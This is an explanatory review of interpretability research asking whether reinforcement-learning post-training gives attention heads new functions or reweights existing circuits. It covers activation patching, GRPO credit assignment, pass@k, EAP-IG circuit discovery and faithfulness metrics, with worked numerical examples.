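# Does Reinforcement-Learning Post-Training Create New Reasoning Heads or Reweight Existing Circuits?

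## Attention heads, circuits and reinforcement-learning post-training

Reinforcement-learning post-training comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text. The developer samples the model's attempts at problems with checkable answers and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This method has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about what it changes inside the network. Some think it produces attention heads, small units within the network, that specialise in reasoning, while others think it changes when and how strongly the model uses mechanisms it learned earlier.

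### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

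A layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits give the probabilities of the next token.

Because each part of the network adds its contribution, an experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the network run as usual. Most experiments on reasoning heads depend on this.

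### What one attention head computes

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head selects earlier tokens to read and writes something derived from them into the residual stream.

The selection comes from a query-key product. The head multiplies the stream at its own position i by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each available position j (its own and all earlier ones) by a matrix W_K to get a key. The match between the two is a dot product:

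score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query vector. Elhage and colleagues leave out the division in their simplified notation, but working models normally include it. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. If three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the head reads mostly from the first.

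What the head writes comes from a value-output product. A matrix W_V extracts a value from each token's stream, the head averages the values using the attention weights a(i, j), and a matrix W_O maps the result back into the stream:

output(i) = W_O Σⱼ a(i, j) W_V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two products are separable. The first determines which tokens the head reads, and the second determines what a token contributes once read. Training could therefore change which tokens a head reads without changing what it does with them, or the reverse. It could also change a head's behaviour without changing any of its four matrices. Queries, keys and values all depend on the residual stream, so when an earlier layer begins to write something different, an unaltered later head may attend to different tokens, and comparing that head's weights before and after training would not reveal the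 change.

The architecture fixes the number of heads before training starts. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total, and Alibaba's more recent Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32, or 1,152. Ordinary post-training changes the model's weights but adds no heads, so it can only change what an existing head does or how much that head matters to some behaviour.

### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

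A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It examines how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

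Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, called name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To check the copying, they computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These results are evidence about a head's function, meaning what it attends to and what it writes.

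Researchers can test a head's importance by ablating it, or removing its output, and measuring how much the behaviour degrades. The simplest method sets the output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the head's usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method and instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The output of an ablated name mover therefore still indicated that a name should come next, but not which name.

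Ablating the name movers caused other heads, called backup name movers, to start copying the name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which this kind of compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. A backup head's importance jumps after the ablation even though the model's weights have not changed, so a rise in importance is weak evidence that a head has gained a new function.

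Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run. For the sentence above, an experimenter would run the model on the original and save a name mover's output at the last position. They would then run the model on a version that ends "Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and replace the head's output at that position with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "John" towards "Mary", that head's output carries information about which name to produce.

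Ablating a head disturbs everything it contributes, whereas patching between two well-chosen prompts isolates whatever differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that inserting an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary, and the two tests can identify different components.

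Two checkpoints of the same model have identical layouts, so the replacement can also come from the same head in the other checkpoint, run on the same tokens. This method, called cross-model patching, allows a direct comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning.

### The stages of training

"Before" needs to be defined carefully, because a modern model is trained in several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for a family of models whose data and intermediate checkpoints the Allen Institute for AI has released.

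A base model is first pretrained to predict the next token. The Olmo team pretrained theirs on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of selected data, in which they deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. Their base model had therefore seen worked reasoning before post-training began, so the boundary between pretraining and post-training is less clean than the name "base model" suggests.

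Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. When another model wrote the answers, this is called distillation. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million examples, whose reasoning came largely from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A distilled model can therefore learn the behaviors of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning without going through reinforcement learning itself.

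Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common form, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The Olmo team paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In a development run on their 7-billion-parameter model, further SFT on the better answers alone cut the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

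The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own answers and a program checks them. For mathematics, the Olmo checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise; for code, it runs tests. (The Olmo team also included open-ended chat, which another language model scored.)

How much reinforcement learning adds depends on the training that came before it. On AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 57.6% after SFT, 62.7% after DPO and 64.6% after reinforcement learning. On the 2024 contest, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 74.6% to 71.6%. Most of this model's skill at contest mathematics was in place before reinforcement learning started, so anyone who attributed the whole difference between the base and finished models to RL would be including gains from SFT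 and DPO.

The same problem affects the best-known reasoning models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, with only rule-based rewards and no SFT. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the more polished R1 model that followed went through SFT on a few thousand example conversations, then RL, then SFT on selected outputs, and then a second round of RL. A difference between R1 and its base model could come from any of these steps. A fair test of a claim about RL compares the trained model with its starting checkpoint, the model from which that RL run began.

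### How GRPO assigns credit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind most of the studies of reasoning heads. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to an older method, PPO, which needs a second network of similar size to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

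Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the basic version, every token of the answer receives this same number. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with negative advantage. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and an optional penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

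If one of five answers to a question is correct, and the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, the mean reward is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. The correct answer is 1.6 above the mean and each wrong answer is 0.4 below it. The squared deviations add up to 2.56 + 4 × 0.16 = 3.2, so the standard deviation is √(3.2/4), or about 0.894. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about +1.79 for the correct answer and −0.45 for each wrong one. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report these values in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* for their training runs, which used groups of five. Another common convention divides the squared deviations by five instead of four, which gives advantages of +2 and −0.5. Under the first convention, if four of the five answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.45 and the wrong one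 has about −1.79.

If all five answers are right, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward for that question contributes nothing to the model's update. GRPO can therefore reinforce a correct answer only after the model has sampled one, which gives some reason to expect it to amplify what the model can already do. This is far from proof, since training on easier questions may help the model solve harder ones later.

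Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a single correct answer under the same +1 and −1 rewards would get an advantage of about 7.9. Ettinger and colleagues drop the division because it inflates the influence of questions that are nearly always or almost never solved. The drawback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that questions with only a few correct answers then count for less, though the model may learn the most from them. Two studies that both report using GRPO may therefore have weighted questions rather differently in training.

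### Measuring what a model can solve

Accuracy on a single attempt does not distinguish a model that cannot solve a problem from one that solves it now and then. For this researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual estimate. From n sampled answers of which c are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

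where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the pool are all wrong. With ten answers and two correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For pass@5 there are 56 ways to pick five wrong answers and 252 ways to pick any five, so the result is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

Pass@1 and pass@5 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets two of ten sampled answers right on each of two problems, and after training gets all ten right on the first and none on the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 0.2 to 0.5, while its average pass@5 falls from 0.78 to 0.5. Patterns like this have led to a continuing dispute over whether RL extends the range of problems a model can solve.

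### The question and its stakes

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that post-training produces new, specialised attention heads. Post-training doesn't change the number of heads, so their claim must be about what existing heads do or how much they matter. The question is whether RL gave some heads functions they lacked in the starting checkpoint or reweighted heads that already had those functions.

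Whether RL reweights existing circuits or builds new functions affects how much interpretability work on base models still applies after training. That work includes circuit maps and tools that detect or induce particular internal states. If RL mostly reweights, many of those descriptions should still hold, though researchers would need to measure again how often and how strongly each circuit operates. If RL builds new functions, a map of the base model will not cover them. This is an inference from how the tools operate, and each tool would still need its own test on the trained model.

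The answer also bears on what RL can teach. Zhu and colleagues argue that evaluations should distinguish between training that adds capability and training that changes how a model accesses capability it already has. If the latter accounts for most of the gain, the starting checkpoint largely limits what RL can achieve, and better pretraining may help more than longer RL. However, new head functions and new abilities may not occur together. A model might solve problems that were previously beyond it by combining existing heads in a new order, or it might develop a new head function that only makes familiar problems easier.

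## What would count as a new attention head

Park and colleagues call a head emergent when it belongs to the trained model's circuit for a task but not to the baseline model's. This definition is easy to apply, since an experimenter only has to find both circuits and compare their heads. But a head can start to matter for a task, and so count as emergent, while doing just what it did before. For example, Qwen3-8B can answer with or without written-out reasoning, and their study found many more heads in its circuit when the reasoning is off. The two modes use identical weights and differ only in the prompt, so none of the extra heads can be new.

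### Function and importance

A head's own weights determine its function, which is what it reads and writes given its input. Its importance, as measured by ablation, also depends on the task, the prompts and the rest of the model.

Evidence about a head's function has to cover both what the head reads and what it writes. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looks for the training examples that produce such heads. It found that a score based only on the attention pattern identified the relevant examples less well than a score that also covered what the head writes.

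A head's importance to a task is a poor guide to its function, even when other evidence seems to support the same interpretation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose removal damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's normal output on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, as would be expected if the head signals which operation to perform. Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying general context rather than an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer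 in any of them, which leaves open whether other heads would pass.

The heads that matter most for a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows grammatical number agreement through pretraining. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all of the number information at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 was the most important. None of the models in the study had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports similar turnover among induction heads. The two most selective heads in one model lost almost all their selectivity by the end of pretraining, though the model could still do induction.

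A function can therefore be new to a head without being new to the model. The layer-13 head may have learned a function it did not have before, but another part of the model already performed it. The strong claim is that reinforcement learning produces functions that no head had in the starting checkpoint.

### Why a head's importance changes

Training can raise a head's importance by changing the head's own weights, so that it reads or writes differently. It can also change the head's input, as when an earlier layer starts to mark certain tokens. Or the head's output may stay the same while later layers start to use it. Ablating the head would show the same rise in importance in all three cases.

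Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to separate the first two. They gave pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models the same input, then copied either a component's output or only its weights from the tuned model into the base model. They measured how far this moved the base model's internal state towards one associated with following the instruction. For an instruction to write in capital letters, copying outputs had the largest effect for attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights had the largest effect more often for single MLP units in early layers. The two sets of components overlapped little. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone recovered little of it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal that training stored mostly in the MLPs.

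This evidence comes from instruction following, and the most detailed analysis covers one instruction. The weight swaps also included only W_Q and W_O, because in many recent models several heads share the same W_K and W_V. The swaps therefore miss any change in the shared matrices. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also point out that a copied head still receives inputs from the receiving model's other layers. If a head's old weights work just as well in the trained model, the head's own weights did not cause the change, but something upstream may have.

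### Four outcomes and their predictions

Four outcomes cover most of what researchers mean when they argue about new heads.

A head has a **new function** if it attends to or writes something that it would not have before training, given the same input. A **recruited head** keeps its old function, but after training the model uses it for a task that did not involve it before. **Reweighting** means a head already served the task and now contributes more or less strongly, or on more or fewer prompts. In a **spread-out change**, many heads and MLPs shift slightly and no small group accounts for the gain.

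| Outcome | Attention patterns | Ablation in each model | Swapping the head's weights | Swapping the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New function | On identical inputs, the head reads different tokens, or reads the same ones and writes something else | Little effect on the task in the starting checkpoint, large effect in the trained model | Old weights remove the head's contribution in the trained model; new weights may add it to the starting checkpoint | The trained output moves the starting checkpoint towards the new behaviour, if later layers can use it |
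| Recruited head | Unchanged on identical inputs; may differ on real prompts because the input differs | Little effect on this task before training, perhaps a large one on another task; large effect after | Little effect in either direction | Helps the starting checkpoint if the head's input changed; does little if only later layers changed |
| Reweighting | Same kinds of token, perhaps more sharply or more often | Hurts both models, by different amounts | Little effect, or a change of strength but not of kind | Makes existing behaviour stronger or weaker |
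| Spread-out change | Slight differences in many heads | No single head's effect changes much | One head does little; many together do more | One head does little; many together do more |

Ablating a head should have the same effect, at least on the task in question, whether the head has a new function or was recruited. A list of emergent heads is based on their importance in the two models, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

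The boundaries between these outcomes are not sharp. Recruitment is reweighting that starts from about zero. How close to zero counts depends on measurement noise, so it makes sense to set the threshold before looking at the results. A head whose attention to the right token rises from 30% to 90% could count as either reweighted or new, but reweighted seems more natural because the rule for choosing the token is the same. One training run can also produce several of these outcomes in different heads.

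### An invented example: one head, two sets of weights, two sets of inputs

Suppose a model working through a long sum has to reuse a subtotal it wrote earlier, and that after reinforcement learning a certain attention head helps it do so. The numbers below are invented.

The experimenter runs both checkpoints on the same tokens and saves the residual stream entering the head's layer at every position. They then run the head four times, once for each combination of old or new weights and old or new stream. To compute the score y(weights, inputs), they pass the head's output straight to the starting checkpoint's final matrix and subtract the logit of a wrong subtotal from that of the correct one.

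| Invented case | Old weights, old inputs | New weights, old inputs | Old weights, new inputs | New weights, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New function | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Recruited head, input changed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Recruited head, later layers changed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reweighting | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Spread-out change | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The total change splits into three parts:

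weight effect = y(new, old) − y(old, old)

input effect = y(old, new) − y(old, old)

interaction = y(new, new) − y(new, old) − y(old, new) + y(old, old)

For the new function, these are 1.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the full rise of 1.8. For the head recruited through its input, they are 0.1, 1.7 and 0. Swapping the head's output between checkpoints, as in cross-model patching, would compare only the first and last columns, where the two cases look identical.

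A large interaction between new weights and new inputs needs careful interpretation. Suppose the score is 0.2 with old weights and old inputs, 0.3 when only the weights or only the inputs are new, and 2.0 when both are new. Perhaps an earlier layer learned to mark subtotals and the head learned to attend to the mark. The head's function has changed, but an experimenter who tested the new weights only on old inputs would miss the change.

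The score on old inputs would also rise from 0.2 to 1.8 if training had only multiplied the head's output by nine, so the experimenter must also check which tokens the head reads and what it writes before calling the function new. The experimenter must also ablate the head in both models, because when later layers have changed, all four scores can be equal even though the head has become more important.

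*TuCo* (2025) is a precedent for half of this design. It measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a given response. At each layer, it feeds the fine-tuned model's residual stream to both the fine-tuned and the pretrained version of the layer and takes the difference between their outputs. For a single head, this would be y(new, new) − y(old, new). The method needs no prior knowledge of the circuit, but it compares whole layers rather than single heads, and it leaves out the effect of changed inputs by design.

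### Which model counts as "before"

In this example, "old" means already present in the starting checkpoint. Many experiments start from a model that has already been through instruction tuning or reasoning training. If a head's function is present in such a model, reinforcement learning did not create it in that run, but it may have come from the earlier post-training and be absent from the pretrained model.

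Zhu and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen3 models, whose earlier post-training had given them a "think" mode with long written reasoning and a "no-think" mode that answers directly. Before the run, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 74% in think mode and 17% in no-think mode on 90 problems from the AIME contest. Training in no-think mode raised the no-think score to 43% and made the answers longer and more reflective. Comparing only the no-think results before and after training could therefore give the false impression that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason.

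To see where training was leading, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the weight changes by factors greater than one. The model began writing the marker that closes a section of reasoning near the end of its answers, where it belongs in think mode. The original model had never done this in 1,260 no-think answers, and the training did not reward it. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below think mode's 74%. They chose the scaling factors on the same 90 problems, so the exact peak means little, but the marker is hard to explain unless the training was reviving think mode. These results don't show that a pretrained Qwen3 model could reason in the same way.

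The prompt format can mislead in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues studied how often models abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In chat format, four aligned models seemed to do this more often than their base models. But most of the base models could barely answer correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can handle, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of the four. A reasoning head could likewise appear to be missing from a base model because the prompt didn't activate it.

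The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to pretraining checkpoints and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. When SFT came first, RL mostly sharpened the model's existing distribution of answers. If this holds more widely, experiments that start from heavily post-trained models will tend to find reweighting partly because of that starting point.

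Showing that a function dates from pretraining requires a comparison with the base model as well as with the checkpoint where RL began. Park and colleagues ran one of their GRPO experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Heads that were already in that model's circuit could have formed during pretraining or instruction tuning.

### Two precedents from supervised fine-tuning

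Researchers asked similar questions about SFT before they studied reasoning models. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 sentences like the ones about Mary and John, for between 1 and 100 passes through the data, and mapped the circuit again at several points. The average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names grew from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after a hundred.

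New heads joined the circuit, but they duplicated mechanisms already in it and contributed little. They accounted for about 2.2 of the circuit's logit gap of 11.5 after three passes, and only 0.41 of 26.65 after a hundred. Most of the gain came from heads in the original circuit. In one example of reweighting, a name mover head attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly.

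Another head, L10H10 (head 10 of layer 10), was a backup name mover before fine-tuning. Afterward, it worked as a name mover in the intact model, and its direct contribution to the logit gap rose from 0.4 to 1.8. It could look new in a comparison of head lists, but it already had this function as a backup in the original model. L10H10 is among the clearest examples of a recruited head in the literature.

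In the same study, Chhabra and colleagues also found heads whose behaviour changed in kind after they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences that ended with the wrong, repeated name. After five passes the logit gap was −11.06, and a name mover that used to promote the correct name now suppressed it and promoted the repeated one. So fine-tuning can reverse what a head does when the training data consistently contradict its original behaviour. We cannot tell from attention patterns and outputs alone whether the reversal came from changes to the head's own weights or to its inputs.

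GPT-2 small could already do the original task almost perfectly, so there was little need for fine-tuning to build anything new. The same limitation may apply to an earlier study of how models track entities in a text, which also found that fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* and chose arithmetic tasks that their models did badly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy from 15.7% to 91.5% on number sequences and from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples.

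They used EAP-IG, a fast estimate of how much each connection matters, to find a circuit at each checkpoint. They then compared changes in its nodes (heads and MLPs) with changes in its edges (the connections between them). Their change rate is

Δ = (1/n) Σₜ (number of nodes or edges that change between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (number in the initial circuit)

where n is the number of steps between checkpoints. On three tasks that they examined closely, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and under LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, and in three models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters. The nodes mostly stayed, though some joined in the middle and later layers.

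Wang, Hu and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit, but by the definitions above it is mostly a new arrangement of existing parts. Changed edges mean that heads receive different inputs or that later components use their outputs differently, and both can happen while each head keeps its function. Nodes also look more stable than edges partly because of the method. A circuit built by selecting edges includes a head as long as it includes one of that head's edges, so nodes will look more stable even if training only nudges some connections across the cut-off. Still, the edge changes seem to carry useful information. When the researchers gave extra trainable capacity to the five layers with the most edge changes, accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 reached 82.7%, against 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

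*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern in instruction tuning. It examined how Qwen, Gemma and Llama models resolve conflicts between a prompt and what they learned in training. The same heads mattered before and after tuning in all three models. Llama's wiring was also stable. In Qwen and Gemma, wiring overlapped less than heads did, with scores of 0.389 and 0.539, but the study had set the threshold for calling a circuit rewired at below 0.3.

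Reinforcement learning may leave even fewer distinct heads to find. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared it with SFT and found that SFT concentrated a new task in a small cluster of heads that were necessary and sufficient for it. Reinforcement learning spread the change across many heads and, at peak performance on the new task, preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than SFT did.

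## Finding the heads that matter in one model

To compare a model before and after training, researchers first have to find which heads matter in each checkpoint. They usually choose pairs of prompts, score every head or connection, keep the highest-scoring ones, and check that the model still shows the behaviour when everything else is disabled. Different choices at any of these steps can pick out different heads in the same model.

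### Prompt pairs, target tokens and measures

Most circuit searches use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs only in the detail of interest. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the pair "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The target tokens are "Paris" and "Rome", and a common measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Both prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

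Heads that respond to any difference between the two prompts, even an unintended one, can end up in the circuit, so the choice of prompts largely defines the behaviour being studied.

### From knockout to path patching

The simplest search is head-by-head knockout, which ablates each head in turn and records how much the measure falls. For GPT-2 small, this takes 144 extra runs per prompt, one for each head. Knockout can miss heads that have backups, as the name movers do.

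Activation patching costs about the same: one run on each prompt, then one corrupted run per head with that head's clean output inserted. With the logit difference (LD) as the measure, the usual score is

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the head's output restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. A head that contributes equally to both prompts scores about 0, even if ablating it would ruin the answer. The score also doesn't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through other heads.

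Path patching separates these routes. To measure how head h affects a later head r, Wang and colleagues run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then rerun the original prompt with h's output taken from the other prompt and all the other heads frozen at their original values, and record the activation r would have had. Finally, they run the original prompt again and replace only r's activation with the recorded one. Any change in the answer must have travelled from h to r without passing through another head.

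In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths and used it to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. On their own, the paths in that account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths in which first-layer heads attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. The standard account was incomplete even for this small model, which would have been hard to tell from attention patterns alone.

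Path patching takes a lot of compute when the researcher doesn't know which connections to test. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Scoring all of them exactly takes two runs per connection, or about 65,000 runs for every prompt pair.

| Method | Approximate cost per prompt pair in GPT-2 small | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Head-by-head knockout | 144 runs | Heads with backups; heads that matter only in combination |
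| Activation patching | 146 runs | Heads that do the same work on both prompts; the route by which a head acts |
| Path patching, every connection | 65,000 runs | Combinations of paths that the researcher does not test together |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Effects that change between the two prompts |
| EAP-IG | A forward and backward pass for each integration step, plus the initial runs | Some of the same effects, since it is still an estimate |

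### The EAP-IG score

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once using gradients, which are the rates at which the measure changes as values inside the model change. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in a head's output between the two prompts roughly estimates the effect of patching.

The estimate is poor if the rate changes between the prompts. The worst case is when the measure is the KL divergence from the clean output, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

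*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Park and colleagues write the score of the edge from component u to a later component v as

score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂(input of v)

- z_u and z′_u are the vectors that u writes into the residual stream on the clean and corrupted prompts.
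- z and z′, without a subscript, are the full sequences of token vectors that enter the model on the two prompts.
- m is the number of integration steps, and k counts them. At step k the model receives a blend that is k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one.
- L is the measure, such as a logit difference or a KL divergence.
- The derivative gives the rate at which L changes as the residual stream entering v changes.
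- The dot multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products.

In an invented example, heads A and B each write a single number, a and b, straight to the output. A writes 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, while B writes 0 and 1. The measure is L = 4a − a² + b, so A's influence levels off as a approaches 2. L is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 5 on the clean one. Putting A's corrupted output into the clean run lowers L from 5 to 1, an effect of 4. Doing the same for B lowers L from 5 to 4, an effect of 1.

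The gradient is 4 − 2a for A and always 1 for B. If both outputs grow evenly as the input moves from corrupted to clean, the scores are as follows.

| Method | Gradients for A | Average | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, gradient at the clean prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EAP, gradient at the corrupted prompt | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, 2 steps | 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, 4 steps | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
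| EAP-IG, 100 steps | from 3.96 down to 0 | 1.98 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Actual patching | – | – | 4 | 1 |

EAP ranks B above A when it uses only the clean gradient. EAP-IG ranks them correctly with two steps and comes close to the true effect with a hundred, the number Park and colleagues used.

In a real model, a head's output rarely changes evenly between the prompts, but EAP-IG gives every step equal weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Circuits found this way from different samples of the same data overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

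The extra steps need not add much compute. In a *CircuitKIT* (2026) test on the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, EAP-IG took about 1.7 times as much compute as plain EAP. EAP-IG also takes less compute than actual patching, but it can be less accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with ACDC, an older method that tests connections by actually patching them. With the same number of edges, EAP-IG circuits reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, against 79–99% for ACDC circuits. EAP-IG needed many more edges to do as well, so its ranking is better used as a shortlist for direct tests.

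### Checking faithfulness

After scoring, the researcher keeps the highest-ranked edges and removes any that no longer connect to the rest. A faithfulness test then runs the model on the clean prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value:

faithfulness = (M_circuit(clean) − M(corrupted)) / (M_full(clean) − M(corrupted))

Here M is the measure. In the invented example, a circuit containing only head A gives L = 4, so its faithfulness is (4 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.8.

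A high score is easier to reach with a large circuit, since the whole network scores 1 by definition. The score also depends on what replaces the excluded parts, a problem that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) raised in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. In one *CircuitKIT* test, a circuit with 371 of the Llama model's 528 heads and MLPs had a perfect score when the other components kept their corrupted values. When the experimenters set those components to zero, the circuit recovered only 35% of the behaviour. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because the circuit can leave out a backup that does the same job.

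The ratio can also be erratic on single prompts. Wu and colleagues found that a 31-edge circuit missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27 on one prompt, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They attribute such extreme values mainly to prompts on which the full model barely changes its answer, which makes the denominator close to zero. Even then, the circuit's output may be close to the model's.

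### How corruption and measure change the result

Zhang and Nanda showed early on how much these choices can affect which heads patching finds. They patched GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, corrupting the second "John" either by adding random noise to its token vector or by replacing it with "Mary". The two kinds of corruption found different heads under each of three measures. With probability as the measure, for example, replacing the name found three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Adding noise found two of the first group and one of the second.

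This is probably because noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean sentences, the name mover heads give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, they show the same pattern with the names reversed, but after noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the outputs of the steering heads recovers the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapped prompts where possible.

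Swapping the second name still missed most of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, almost every method they tried found all three. This corruption changes which name the model has to copy, whereas swapping the later name mainly affects the evidence about which name to avoid.

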